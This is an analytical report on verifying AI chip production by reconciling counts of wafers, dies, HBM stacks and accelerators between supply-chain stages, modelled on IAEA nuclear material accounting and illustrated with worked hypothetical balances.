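# Cross-checking AI chip counts between supply-chain stages to detect diversion

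## What is counted, who makes it, and why anyone would check

Cross-checking AI chip counts is a proposed method for finding out whether AI accelerators, the specialised processors that train and run large AI models, have been diverted or made without being reported. No company makes an accelerator alone. One firm makes the computing part, others make the memory, a plant joins the two, and another company puts the result into a server. Each knows how many parts it received, spoiled and shipped, and one firm's shipments ought to match the next firm's receipts. If they don't match, and ordinary waste can't explain the difference, then someone has made a mistake or has made or sold chips without recording them. Nuclear inspectors have kept similar accounts of uranium and plutonium for decades.

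### From blank wafer to data centre

The American company Nvidia, for example, designs the Blackwell generation of data-centre processors but does not manufacture them. Production begins at a foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs. For nearly all advanced accelerators, the foundry is Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). It starts with a blank disc of silicon, called a wafer, and builds up circuits on it layer by layer over some months, until a grid of identical rectangles covers the disc. Each rectangle is a logic die, the part of an accelerator that does the computing. Blackwell's dies are about as big as a lithography machine can print in one exposure.

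Before a saw cuts the wafer into separate dies, a test machine touches fine probes to each die and records which ones work. This is the first stage at which anyone can count chips rather than wafers. A wafer count alone doesn't give the number of working chips, because some dies on every wafer fail.

Wafer totals also cover chips for phones, PCs and networking gear, which compete for the same production lines. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates that only about 11% of the world's leading-edge logic wafers in 2024 and 2025 went to the four leading American designers of AI chips (Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon). An inspector who knew exactly how many wafers TSMC had processed would know very little about accelerators without knowing whose design each wafer carried.

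An accelerator also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which comes in stacks of memory dies that sit beside the logic die so that data travels only a short distance. Three companies make HBM, none of which makes the logic dies: SK hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and the American firm Micron at plants in Taiwan and Japan. Epoch AI estimates that the same four designers used nearly all the world's HBM in the second half of 2025, whereas they use only a small share of logic wafers. A stack of HBM is therefore a far better sign than a logic wafer that an accelerator will be made.

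Advanced packaging combines logic dies and HBM stacks into one package. In TSMC's version, called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), the plant places them side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon wiring with far denser connections than an ordinary package has. A Blackwell processor contains two logic dies and eight HBM stacks. The finished package is called an accelerator, both before and after it is mounted in a server.

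Packaging is also the first stage where counts can be checked against each other. A plant that received 20,000 good Blackwell dies and 80,000 HBM stacks, and used them all, should have made about 10,000 accelerators, minus any it ruined. If it reports 9,000, there is reason to ask about the other 1,000, based on the records of two separate suppliers.

Final test then checks that the whole package works at its rated speed. Packaging firms may do this themselves or send the packages to specialist test houses. A failure at this point is expensive because one bad package can waste two good dies and eight good stacks, and the accounts must show all ten parts as lost.

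In the remaining stage, assembly, workers mount accelerators on boards, slide the boards into trays or servers, and fill racks with them. Contract manufacturers such as Foxconn and Wistron, known in the trade as original design manufacturers, do much of this work. Some data centre customers buy servers directly from Nvidia, and others buy from server brands such as Super Micro, Dell, Lenovo, Gigabyte and HPE. Others use resellers, which buy from a few large distributors. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) names only three major distributors (TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics) but describes the resellers as numerous, small and spread around the world. The supply chain thus widens from very few companies at the start to a great many at the end.

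### Arizona to Taiwan and back

These steps happen in different countries. TSMC now makes Blackwell wafers in volume at its plant near Phoenix, Arizona, where it and Nvidia produced the first one in October 2025, but all of its CoWoS capacity is in Taiwan. TSMC therefore ships everything its American plants make to Taiwan for packaging, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and Intel tout homegrown American chip supply chain prowess*. A Blackwell die from Arizona travels roughly 7,000 miles before anyone cuts it from its wafer. In Taiwan it is packaged with memory from South Korea, Japan or Taiwan itself. Foxconn and Wistron are setting up plants in Houston and Fort Worth, Texas, that will build accelerators from Taiwan into trays and racks, so silicon from Arizona will cross the Pacific twice before it reaches them.

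Wafers leave Phoenix and accelerators come back, so the American records of the two trips can't match until someone converts both counts to the same unit. But falsifying the whole trail would usually require companies under three governments to enter the same false numbers.

Accounts that list TSMC in Taiwan as the only packager would be out of date within about two years. Amkor, a packaging company, expects to start production in Arizona in early 2028, and TSMC will buy packaging and testing from it under a ten-year agreement made in June 2026. TSMC also plans to have its own CoWoS capacity in Arizona before 2029. SK hynix aims to mass-produce HBM at a packaging plant in Indiana from the second half of 2028. According to Tom's Hardware, Google has reportedly booked Intel to package more than three million of its in-house accelerators in 2028.

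### Diversion, undeclared production, and who worries about which

Diversion means moving declared chips or components to an undeclared user or use. Suppose a server assembler receives 8,000 accelerators, builds 1,000 servers with eight in each, and reports shipping all of them to an approved data centre abroad, but 100 of the servers go to a buyer it cannot legally supply. Every accelerator was recorded when it left the factory. Comparing the assembler's report with the data centre's own receipts, which show only 900 servers, could reveal the diversion.

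Undeclared production means making chips that never enter the accounts. For example, a foundry might run fifty extra wafers of an accelerator design without recording them, and a packaging plant might join the dies to memory that it has falsely written off as defective. Customers would still receive everything they ordered. A discrepancy can appear only where an honest firm has records of the same goods. The memory maker, for instance, may know that it shipped working stacks and received no complaint about them.

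Export-control agencies mostly worry about diversion. Avellar and Grunewald propose that the US agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), check where an exported chip is, who has it and what they use it for. The number of chips TSMC made last quarter is not in itself a compliance question. Avellar and Grunewald think BIS could not feasibly trace the complete paper trail for every chip, because chips can pass through many middlemen and jurisdictions and it is hard to hold anyone liable once a third party has resold them. They suggest tracing a random sample instead, but they consider even that a weak check because people can forge documents.

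Still, BIS could use better totals, because an inspector visiting a data centre has to know how many chips should be there. The agency's licence applications and export filings show cumulative shipments, not what a building currently holds. Its general record-keeping rules don't require inventory logs, although one class of pre-approved data centres must keep them and report twice a year. Comparing totals between stages also requires less than a paper trail for every chip, so the feasibility objection applies only in part. It still applies to resellers at the far end of the supply chain, where nobody is in a position to supply even the totals.

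The inspectors of an international agreement would have to worry about both smuggling and secret production. If states had promised not to train AI systems above a certain size, a hidden stock of accelerators from either source would threaten the agreement. Inspectors would also have to consider that a state that breaks a treaty may order its own companies to keep false books, whereas a smuggler hides things from his government.

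### The proposals so far

Most of the thinking about production accounts comes from people considering treaties. In an appendix to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) works out how inspectors might verify a country's declared stock of AI chips with methods adapted from nuclear treaties. Baker considers the possibilities that a declared factory might under-report its output or install undeclared machines, that a state might build a secret factory, and that someone might divert finished chips from a data centre, from storage, in transit, or from a site that is supposed to destroy them. To counter under-reporting, Baker suggests putting instruments on the chip-making machines, tracking the factory's purchases of materials, and continuously monitoring whatever passes through its gates. Baker tentatively judges the whole scheme highly reliable, but presents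 it to show that such a scheme could work and says explicitly that it is not a recommendation.

There is some mathematics in Baker's report, and it is worth seeing what it is for. Say that a register lists N chips and M of them are not where they should be. A chip picked at random is in its place with probability 1 − M/N, so n independent picks all turn out fine with probability (1 − M/N)ⁿ. To have a chance p of hitting at least one missing chip, inspectors need

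n = log(1 − p) / log(1 − M/N)

examinations, multiplied by the number of rounds they carry out in a year. With a deliberately extravagant register of 2.5 billion chips and 100,000 missing, a 90% chance takes about 58,000 examinations; with 10,000 missing it takes about 580,000. This is a good way to test whether the chips on a list are where the list puts them. It can't find a chip that never got onto the list, which is the job that production accounts would have to do.

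In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) propose a register of key production sites, a chain of custody in which firms document each transfer and storage of components, and physical inspection of chip factories, including inventory audits. They expect new chips to be easier to follow than existing ones, because fewer than 20 facilities fabricate cutting-edge chips. They rate factory inspection as highly feasible within a year. However, their ratings assume worldwide political will comparable to that behind the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, so the year would start only once governments had that will. Al Ramiah and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, similarly propose a global registry to which chipmakers would report production volumes, technical specifications and sales.

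The nearest thing to a legal text is the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Its Article VI would require monitoring of HBM and logic chip fabrication, testing, packaging and assembly, and would halt production at any plant that could not be monitored. The accompanying notes call monitoring existing production "quite feasible" because so few firms are involved. The paper makes a partial exception for China, whose emerging domestic supply chain already produces some notable AI chips. This matters for cross-checking because the more of the chain sits in one country, the more of the records fall under one government.

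*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight such proposals and finds that six call for tracking chip production, but only three for inspecting the factories. It concludes that tracking chips from fabrication to installation, together with controls on transfers and factories, is technically sufficient to keep new chips inside a monitored system. If tracking fails, it adds, governments can halt production at the handful of plants that matter. This fallback makes the conclusion safer but less informative, because the ability to close factories doesn't show that the counting works. The paper leaves aside legal, commercial and sovereignty problems, and it assumes that each country carries out its part correctly, which is what the other side would want to check.

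### The chips already out there

These accounts cover only chips that leave the factory after the accounts open, so chips already in use need a separate opening count. Scher and colleagues provide for one in Article V of their draft. Each country would have 120 days to register every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and would then update the register at least every 90 days.

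The opening count is likely to be harder. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI data in which 15.7 million of some 20.2 million frontier AI chips have a known corporate owner. Chinese owners hold about 1.1 million of the other 4.5 million, and a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners holds the rest. Koopmanschap and Barten guess that further investigation would leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for.

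Parts need an opening count as well. Epoch AI reports that Samsung shipped an estimated seven million HBM stacks to Chinese customers in December 2024, just before American controls ended that trade. At eight stacks each, that would be enough for 875,000 accelerators, though the number per accelerator varies by design. Any stacks still in storage could go into new accelerators without creating a discrepancy in an account that started later and did not count them.

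### What nobody has written down

None of these proposals sets out a full reconciliation, with a balance for each stage and a tolerance for unintentional error. Baker lists instruments and inspections. Scher and Thiergart defer the details of production tracking to future work, as do Koopmanschap and Barten. Article VI leaves the definition of a chip production facility, the list of monitored activities and the monitoring methods to an annex that doesn't exist yet.

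Somebody still has to settle some mundane details: what unit each stage reports in, how many usable dies to expect from a wafer, how much spoilage a packaging plant may claim without being questioned, and how many missing accelerators the system must be able to detect. Suppose the count comes out 3% short. The shortfall could be scrap, or it could be diverted accelerators. If output were five million a year, a hypothetical but plausible figure, 3% would be 150,000 accelerators. Baker assumed that 10,000 to 100,000 would be enough for a serious violation.

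## How nuclear inspectors account for material, and what carries over to chips

Whether a 3% shortfall is alarming depends on how large a shortfall a factory would show without any diversion. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) have worked on that question for nuclear material since the 1970s. They check that states aren't diverting uranium or plutonium from civil nuclear programmes to make weapons. Plant operators keep the accounts, governments pass them on, and the inspectors check them against their own measurements.

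### Closing a balance

The operator first divides the plant into balance areas. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines a balance area as one where it is possible to determine the quantity in every transfer in or out, and the stock inside whenever necessary. A fuel factory might have one area for the workshops that handle uranium powder and another for the store of finished fuel. A state may also ask for a special area around a process step that involves commercial secrets, so that inspectors can compare what enters with what leaves without studying the step itself. A chip foundry would presumably want the same arrangement.

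The operator then measures whatever crosses each boundary and keeps a running total. Periodically, usually once a year, the staff take a physical inventory, which means that they measure all the material actually present. The gap is the difference between the running total and the physical inventory:

gap = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Material that the operator has measured and thrown away is subtracted from the book total, just as shipments are. Inspectors call the difference between that total and the physical inventory "material unaccounted for", or MUF.

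Suppose a fuel factory starts the year with 400 kg of uranium, receives 1,000 kg, ships 950 kg in finished fuel and discards 10 kg of measured waste. It should have 440 kg left. The staff find 437 kg, so the gap is 3 kg. This is normal, because the IAEA expects a typical measurement error of about 0.3% at uranium fuel factories, which is 3 kg on 1,000 kg of receipts. If the staff had found 443 kg, the gap of minus 3 kg would be just as normal.

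The 437 kg then becomes the opening stock for the following year, and the missing 3 kg drops out of the accounts. An operator who lost 3 kg every year could show only a small gap each time, so inspectors also add up the gaps over several years and look for a trend.

When material moves between plants, inspectors also look at the shipper-receiver difference, which is the amount the sender stated minus the amount the recipient measured. In the IAEA's example, a drum of uranium oxide leaves with a stated 100 kg and the recipient measures 95 kg, so the difference is 5 kg. The IAEA also matches shipments with receipts across national borders, and twice a year it sends governments the results and asks for any missing information. This is the part of nuclear inspection closest to cross-checking chip counts between companies.

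The comparison is only as accurate as the sender's figure. At the Tokai plant in Japan, which extracts plutonium from spent reactor fuel, the sender's figure was an estimate, and nobody measured the plutonium until it reached the plant. In January 2003 Japan admitted that the differences since 1977 added up to 206 kg, nearly 3% of the plutonium the plant was thought to have handled. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, recounts that a few months later Japan reduced the unexplained part to 59 kg by attributing 106 kg to liquid waste, 29 kg to radioactive decay and 12 kg to the metal casings of the fuel. Lyman doubts that anyone could have worked out such precise figures from materials so hard to measure.

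### How much, and how soon

The IAEA's standard agreement with states sets a goal of "timely detection" of the diversion of "significant quantities" but defines neither term. A group of technical advisers spent several years working out numbers for both and delivered them in 1977. Cochran (2005) points out in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* that the advisers offered the numbers as provisional guidelines for planning inspections, and the agency accepted them on that basis.

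A significant quantity is roughly the amount of nuclear material that could be enough to make a bomb, allowing for what would be wasted in the process. It is 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 75 kg of uranium-235 in low-enriched uranium, which would need further enrichment first. Cochran considers the amounts for plutonium and highly enriched uranium about eight times too large.

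How soon inspectors need to detect a diversion depends on how quickly a state could turn the material into weapon parts. The IAEA estimates that this would take 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal, one to three months for plutonium in spent fuel, and 3 to 12 months for low-enriched uranium. It usually aims to detect a diversion of these materials within one month, three months and one year, respectively. Cochran finds it puzzling that the one-month goal is longer than the 7 to 10 days it is supposed to match, and thinks that detection within either period would leave too little time for diplomacy.

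Chips can also be ranked by how soon a thief could use them. A diverted accelerator is like plutonium metal because the new owner can use it almost at once, given a server and electricity. Loose logic dies are more like spent fuel, because the thief still needs HBM stacks and access to an advanced packaging plant. An inspector would therefore want to close the accounts for finished accelerators more often than for dies.

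### Items and bulk material

Nuclear material is in item form if it consists of individually identifiable units, such as fuel assemblies or sealed drums. In bulk form, it is a liquid, a gas, a powder, or a large number of small pieces that are not identified individually. The IAEA treats fuel pellets as bulk material when the accounts don't identify each pellet, even though pellets are solid and countable.

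Most reactors are item facilities, where fuel assemblies arrive, stay intact and leave, and inspectors check identities and seals. The gap between the records and the physical inventory should be zero, and if it isn't, somebody has to find out why. At plants that handle bulk material, the IAEA expects a gap, because no measurement is perfect and some material sticks to the equipment. Inspectors there need statistics to decide whether the gap is larger than ordinary error could explain.

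That error varies widely by type of facility. The IAEA expects a standard deviation of 0.2% at uranium enrichment plants, 1% at plants that separate plutonium from spent fuel, 4% at separate stores for scrap, and 25% at stores for waste. A dishonest operator therefore has a reason to classify as much material as possible as waste, where losses are harder to detect.

### When ordinary error exceeds a bomb's worth

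A plutonium plant with an error of 1% that handles 800 kg a year has a typical error of 8 kg, a whole significant quantity. Large plants handle far more. In 1990 Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology worked out the consequences for Rokkasho, a Japanese plant designed to process 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year, for which 8 kg is only about 0.1% of the annual plutonium. Lyman gives the formula the IAEA then used for the smallest loss that accounts could be expected to detect:

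E = 3.29 × δ × A

Here δ is the relative measurement error and A is the amount of plutonium processed between physical inventories. The factor 3.29 comes from requiring a 95% probability of detection and a 5% false-alarm rate. A later section discusses this kind of choice for chips. With a 1% error and one inventory a year, Miller calculated a value of 246 kg, more than thirty significant quantities.

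Lyman revisited this argument fifteen years later and concluded that little had improved, partly because the IAEA still listed an expected error of 1% in 2001. The 2022 glossary also lists 1%, but the agency set these values in the 1970s as a standard that plants could achieve in normal operation, so an unchanged figure doesn't show how much the instruments have improved.

Experience at actual plants is better evidence. At a plutonium fuel factory in Tokai, powder collected in the sealed boxes where staff handled it, and by 1994 the gap had grown to about 69 kg. The operator had built an instrument to measure the powder in place, but its uncertainty was about 15%, or roughly 10 kg. So even if all 69 kg was in the boxes, the measurements couldn't rule out that a bomb's worth was missing. The operator eventually spent $100 million to remove and clean out the old boxes and install new ones,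 and announced in November 1996 that the gap was below 10 kg.

The leak at Thorp, a British reprocessing plant, is harder to classify because the accounts did reveal it, but only after eight months. A broken pipe let out 83 cubic metres of dissolved fuel containing about 190 kg of plutonium, or more than twenty significant quantities. Several of the safety instruments weren't working, and the plant's own accountants were the first to notice, when they found an odd shipper-receiver difference in March 2005. If the plutonium had been stolen instead, the thief would have had months to get away.

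Closing the balance more often would reduce the error, because less material would pass through each time. Miller calculated that weekly inventories would be enough to detect the sudden removal of 8 kg from a large plant. But Lyman notes that a full inventory of such a plant also takes about a week. Operators would therefore have to estimate the material inside running equipment, which introduces other errors.

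More frequent accounting also doesn't help detect a thief who takes a little at a time. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *MUF and SigmaMUF*, the statisticians Avenhaus and Jaech showed that, for a fixed rate of false alarms, the best test for a slow loss over a year is a single material balance for the whole year. Twelve monthly tests are no better and may be worse, because the amount stolen each month can be too small to distinguish from that month's measurement error. Splitting a plant into smaller areas helps inspectors find where the material went, but it doesn't make a slow loss easier to detect either.

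For chip accounts, this means that checking more stages doesn't necessarily catch more diversion. If the problem is uncertainty about yield, dividing a foundry's production line into ten areas won't help much to detect small, steady theft. Comparing several companies' figures is useful because a company that falsifies its own can't easily falsify its customer's.

### Seals, cameras and surprise visits

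The IAEA has never relied on accounting alone. Its *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* (2008) describes accounting as the fundamental measure, and containment and surveillance as "important complementary measures". Containment includes, for example, sealing a drum after its contents are measured. If inspectors later find the seal unbroken, they have good reason to trust the earlier measurement. Surveillance mostly means cameras. A camera pointed at a door that no plutonium should pass through works equally well whether the plant's measurement error is 0.1% or 1%.

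Inspectors can also look for things that a material balance would not show. In Physics and Society (1990), a newsletter of the American Physical Society, D. W. Swindle describes an arrangement that six countries worked out in the early 1980s for plants that enrich uranium in centrifuges. The countries were more concerned about secret production of weapons-grade uranium than about missing low-enriched uranium. Inspectors could therefore demand entry to the centrifuge halls at random, between four and twelve times a year, and the operator had to let them in within two hours. J. E. Lovett, a former IAEA official, argued in the same issue that safeguards at reprocessing plants can be effective too.

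None of this refutes Miller's arithmetic. Defenders of the system can accept that material accounting won't detect a loss of 8 kg at Rokkasho and still argue that a thief would also have to get past the cameras. How much the cameras add is hard to quantify. Lyman is sceptical, noting that the people who designed the safeguards at Rokkasho gave most of the credit to "open and full cooperation" with the operator and the Japanese government. The IAEA shares its analytical laboratory there with the operator. A system that relies on such cooperation might work badly in a country that wanted to cheat.

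The historical record doesn't settle the matter either. Baker finds that the IAEA's older system, which concentrated on declared plants, repeatedly missed secret ones, most notably in Iraq. The stronger version, which gives inspectors wider access, has no known major failures. That is encouraging, but a diversion small enough to hide within measurement error would go undetected. The known failures suggest that chip inspectors should worry at least as much about factories outside the accounts as about errors within them.

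### Chips as items, chips as bulk

A packaged accelerator with a serial number is an item, so from final test onwards chip inspectors can count items, as nuclear inspectors do at a reactor. If a packaging plant ships 10,000 accelerators and the server assembler records receiving 9,990, the ten missing serial numbers need investigating, whatever the plant's yield. Measurement error can't explain the difference. Delivery times can, because some accelerators may still be in transit when the accounts close, but those will turn up in the next period.

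Wafers and untested dies have to be accounted for like bulk material, although for a different reason than plutonium powder. Inspectors can count wafers exactly and know from the design how many dies are on each, but they don't know exactly what share of the dies will work. Suppose a foundry starts 1,000 wafers with 60 dies on each, and inspectors expect a yield of 70%, or 42,000 good dies. The packaging plant receives 40,200. The yield may have been 67%, which would not be unusual, or it may have been 70%, with 1,800 good dies diverted, enough for 900 Blackwell processors.

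A foundry that sends untested wafers to the packaging plant is in much the same position as the companies that shipped spent fuel to Tokai. It can report an estimate of how many good dies it sent, but the recipient will be the first to learn the actual number. Testing the wafers before shipment solves this problem, provided both sides use the same test.

HBM stacks are somewhere between items and bulk material. The memory maker tests them before shipping, so both it and the packaging plant can count good stacks. Under the IAEA's definition, they would still be bulk material unless the records identified each one. This matters because, without that identification, an operator could take a good stack and leave a dead one in its place without changing the count.

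Counting only finished accelerators would often be enough to detect diversion, but inspectors also need the accounts for earlier stages (wafers, dies and memory) to find undeclared production, even though the errors are largest there.

The IAEA calls hiding a theft inside the normal error "diversion into MUF" (material unaccounted for). The operator takes material, records the true remaining stock and relies on the gap looking like measurement error. The IAEA's glossary also warns of "MUF tuners", entries such as discarded waste that an operator can adjust to make the gap any size if nobody verifies them. The reported number of dies that failed a test would be well suited to the same use.

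Inspectors at Rokkasho are trying to detect the diversion of 0.1% of the plant's annual plutonium. Baker's range for a serious violation, 10,000 to 100,000 accelerators, would be 0.2% to 2% of the hypothetical output of five million a year. Detecting a diversion at the upper end of that range looks much easier than the nuclear problem, and at the lower end about as hard. But in the wafer example, a change of three percentage points in yield shifted the number of good dies by more than 4%, whereas Miller was worried about an error of 1%.

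### Where the analogy fails

Plutonium can stick to a pipe or end up in a waste tank, but the only way it disappears is by decaying, at a rate that physicists can calculate. If inspectors can't account for all of it, either a measurement is wrong or the missing material is somewhere else. No physical law conserves the number of good dies, however, and a fault in one machine can ruin a thousand of them without anything leaving the building.

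The total number of dies from a wafer, good and bad, stays the same until someone destroys some. Inspectors could therefore include failed dies in their accounts and demand to see them, and the count should match exactly. A match would show that nobody had removed any dies, but not that the rejected ones were really defective.

A die counts as good if it passes a test whose limits the manufacturer or its customer chose. If they lower the required speed a little, some dies that would have been rejected become products. The amount of plutonium in a drum, by contrast, doesn't depend on who measures it, and the IAEA can take its own sample to check. An inspector who wanted to repeat a chip test would need suitable equipment and the test program, which the companies may regard as a trade secret. A die that fails may still be useful to a buyer who can't legally get a better one, whereas under the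 IAEA's rules, nuclear waste leaves the system only when the agency has determined that the material is no longer usable or can't practicably be recovered.

Finally, a kilogram of plutonium is the same unit in every plant, and 8 kg has been the significant quantity for decades. Chip accounting requires converting wafer counts into die counts and die counts into accelerator counts, with conversion factors that change with each product. It also requires a new yield estimate for each new die. The IAEA bases its own estimates of measurement error on records often built up over many inspections of the same kind of material. A foundry might move on to its next product before a chip inspector could collect that much data on the current one.

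## Drawing up the accounts: stages, units and conversion factors

To compare a foundry's wafers with a packaging plant's accelerators, an inspector needs a count of what passed through each stage and the conversion factors between stages. The companies have to supply both for each product separately.

### The records

Companies at each stage report the figures that go into that stage's balance, including stock on the cut-off date, the day everyone closes the accounts. The table lists the minimum figures to report. A lot is a batch of wafers or parts that moves through a factory together.

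| Stage | Counts for the period | Stock on the cut-off date | Records kept by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundry | Wafers started, scrapped, finished and shipped, for each design | Wafers on the line and in store | Lot and wafer number |
| Wafer test | Dies tested, passed and failed | Untested wafers, good dies, failed dies | Wafer number and position on the wafer |
| Memory maker | HBM stacks passed and shipped, for each type and customer | Good stacks in store | Lot, or serial number if the maker marks each stack |
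| Packaging and final test | Good dies and stacks received; packages started, passed and failed; accelerators shipped | Unused dies and stacks, unfinished packages, finished accelerators | Lot until final test, then serial number |
| Server assembler | Accelerators received, mounted, returned and shipped | Loose accelerators, unfinished and finished servers | Serial number |

Chip factories already keep many of these records for their own purposes. *Modelling and Control of Production Systems based on Observed Inter-event Times* (2022), a doctoral thesis, uses lot records from a Bosch plant in Reutlingen, Germany, to predict how long products take to move through the plant. Wafers there travel in lots of 25 through several hundred process steps. Bosch doesn't make AI accelerators at Reutlingen, but any factory with that many steps has to track each lot.

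Lots become harder to follow once wafers are sawn into dies. Embedded Computing Design's *Accelerate Complex Chipmaking with Single Device Tracking* describes factories splitting and merging lots, and grading devices separately. If a packaging plant combines parts of three lots into one, its records have to show which three lots it used and how many dies came from each. Otherwise nobody can trace the new lot back to the foundry's wafers.

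A die can be uniquely identified by its wafer and its position on that wafer, even before it has a serial number. Amkor's *Adding Value with Unit Level Traceability ULT in Automotive Packaging* (2020) describes a system that stores the wafer number and die position for each finished car chip. Staff can retrieve them electrically or by scanning a barcode on the package. A similar record for a Blackwell processor would link one serial number to two wafer positions and eight HBM stacks.

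Companies should report stock as a number of chips rather than a dollar value. In its published accounts, Nvidia valued its finished goods at $8.8 billion in January 2026 but gave no number of chips, so Epoch AI had to estimate one. It assumed that 70% to 80% of Nvidia's inventory by value was AI processors. The ten-point width of that range is equivalent to $880 million of finished goods, which would be about 250,000 chips at Epoch AI's estimated production cost of $3,480 for an H200, an older Nvidia accelerator.

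The company that physically holds the stock should report it, whoever owns it. Google and Amazon, for example, rely on outside partners to have their accelerators made and packaged. Epoch AI points out that finished chips the partners haven't shipped yet don't appear on Google's or Amazon's balance sheet.

### How many dies fit on a wafer

The simplest estimate divides the wafer's area by the die's area. A wafer 300 mm across has an area of about 70,700 mm², enough for 88 dies of 800 mm². This is too many because, as the textbook supplement *Integrated Circuit Cost* notes, rectangular dies can't fill the area next to a round edge. AnySilicon, a chip-industry website, gives a formula that subtracts the dies lost there. For a square die it is

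dies per wafer = πd² / 4S − πd / √(2S)

where d is the usable diameter of the wafer and S is the area of the die. Epoch AI assumes that a foundry can't use the outer 3 mm, which leaves a diameter of 294 mm. With dies of 800 mm², the formula gives 84.9 − 23.1 = 61.8, or about 62.

Dies usually aren't square. De Vries (2005), in *Investigation of gross die per wafer formulas*, compared several formulas with exact counts and found that the mean of a die's width and height is the right measure for its shape. For a 25 by 32 mm die, that mean is 28.5 mm, and dividing πd by √2 times the mean in the second term changes the result only from 61.8 to 61.9.

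Other details matter more. An inspector who forgot about the 3 mm edge would expect 65 dies on each wafer instead of 62. Over 20,000 wafers, with 70% of dies usable, that error would add more than 20,000 nonexistent accelerators to the expected total. The die calculator from TechInsights, a chip-analysis company, also lets users adjust the width of the streets (the gaps left for the saw) and the number of sites taken up by test structures. The foundry should therefore declare the exact number of dies from the design's wafer map, and inspectors can confirm it by counting the dies on a wafer. The formula is still useful for checking whether a declared number is plausible.

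### From accelerators back to wafers and memory

Epoch AI works backwards from finished accelerators to the parts that went into them. Its formula for logic wafers is

wafers needed = accelerators / (accelerators' worth of dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield)

A wafer holds 62 dies, enough for 31 accelerators at two dies each. Entering 62 instead of 31 would halve the calculated number of wafers. The formula includes packaging yield because when a package fails, the good dies in it are usually lost too.

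The packaging plant also uses wafers, but these carry interposers instead of logic dies. The formula for them is

packaging wafers needed = accelerators / (packages per packaging wafer × packaging yield)

Epoch AI estimates the number of packages per wafer by laying out the logic dies and 11 by 11 mm HBM stacks, then calculating how many interposers of the resulting size fit on a 300 mm wafer. Logic wafers are also 300 mm across, so a report that gives only a number of "wafers" could refer to either logic or interposer wafers.

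For memory, the formula is

HBM stacks needed = accelerators × stacks per accelerator / packaging yield

Epoch AI does this calculation in dollars because its figures for the total HBM market are in dollars, but accounts should use stacks. Gigabytes would also be a poor unit, because stacks vary in capacity. Nvidia's B200 and B300 Blackwell processors both have eight stacks, but the B200 has 192 GB of memory and the B300 has 288 GB. The same number of gigabytes would therefore mean 50% more stacks if it all went into B200s than if it all went into B300s.

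The number of memory stacks can differ between versions of one product. According to IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made*, two versions of Nvidia's H100 ship with five stacks enabled, and a third, the H100 NVL, ships with six. If a plant mounts six stacks, it has used six even if one is switched off, so the conversion factor has to be the number mounted, which a specification sheet may not show.

Testing the dies before packaging also matters. *Chiplet Actuary* (2022), which models the cost of chips made from several dies, warns that simply multiplying the yields of successive steps doesn't work for such chips, because their manufacture is more complicated. If a plant packaged untested dies in pairs and 70% of dies were good, both dies would be good in only 49% of packages, assuming faults occur independently. The plant would make far fewer working accelerators from the same wafers and waste HBM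 on more than half the packages. Testing first keeps bad dies out, so the formulas above can apply the die yield once per die and the packaging yield once per package.

### A hypothetical quarter

Suppose a foundry finishes 20,000 wafers of one accelerator design in a quarter, and the packaging plant uses every good die. The figures in the table are invented, but the 70% die yield is within the 50% to 85% range that Epoch AI considers typical for advanced chips.

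| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate dies | 20,000 wafers × 62 | 1,240,000 |
| Usable dies | 70% of 1,240,000 | 868,000 |
| Packages started | 868,000 / 2 | 434,000 |
| HBM stacks used | 434,000 × 8 | 3,472,000 |
| Packages lost | 4% of 434,000 | 17,360 |
| Accelerators | 434,000 − 17,360 | 416,640 |
| Servers | 416,640 / 8 | 52,080 |

Working backward through the formulas gives the same numbers. For instance, 416,640 / (31 × 0.7 × 0.96) is 20,000 wafers. If 14 packages fit on each packaging wafer, the plant also used 31,000 packaging wafers.

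An inspector can now estimate how many packages the plant started in three ways: from the dies, from the HBM stacks and from the packaging wafers. If the plant reported 424,000 packages and secretly made another 10,000, it would have to explain 20,000 missing dies, 80,000 missing stacks and about 700 missing packaging wafers. It might persuade the foundry to report a slightly lower yield, which would explain the dies. But the memory maker's records would still include 80,000 stacks that the plant couldn't account for, or 2.3% of all the stacks shipped there.

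American export rules already require one balance of this kind. BIS's *License Exception High Bandwidth Memory (HBM)* allows companies to send some less advanced HBM to countries under an American arms embargo, including China, without an individual licence. The seller must ship the memory directly to the packaging site. *New BIS License Type C71*, a notice to exporters, attributes this condition to the risk of diversion. If the site's owner isn't based in the United States or one of certain partner countries, the finished packages must go back to the seller, who checks that they contain as many HBM units as it shipped. A discrepancy of more than 1% is a "Red Flag", which the seller must resolve before passing on the packages or sending more memory to the site or to the chip's designer. If the seller can't resolve it, it must report the discrepancy to BIS within 60 days.

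With the numbers in the example, an honest plant would trigger this flag every quarter. Its finished accelerators would contain 138,880 (4%) fewer stacks than the memory maker sent, because the rest were in failed packages. The rule compares only the stacks sent with those in finished packages, so the seller has to find out about the failures some other way. If the plant reported failed packages and leftover stacks separately, as in the list of records above, the seller could subtract them and ask only about any stacks still missing.

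### The weeks between stages

The example so far ignores the time between stages. Epoch AI assumes about ten weeks pass between the completion of a logic wafer and the sale of the accelerator, and about eight between the start of packaging and the sale. It takes these figures from public industry sources, which give ranges of 8 to 14 weeks for logic and 6 to 10 for packaging. The FAQ for the same dataset, however, gives the logic assumption as 12 weeks.

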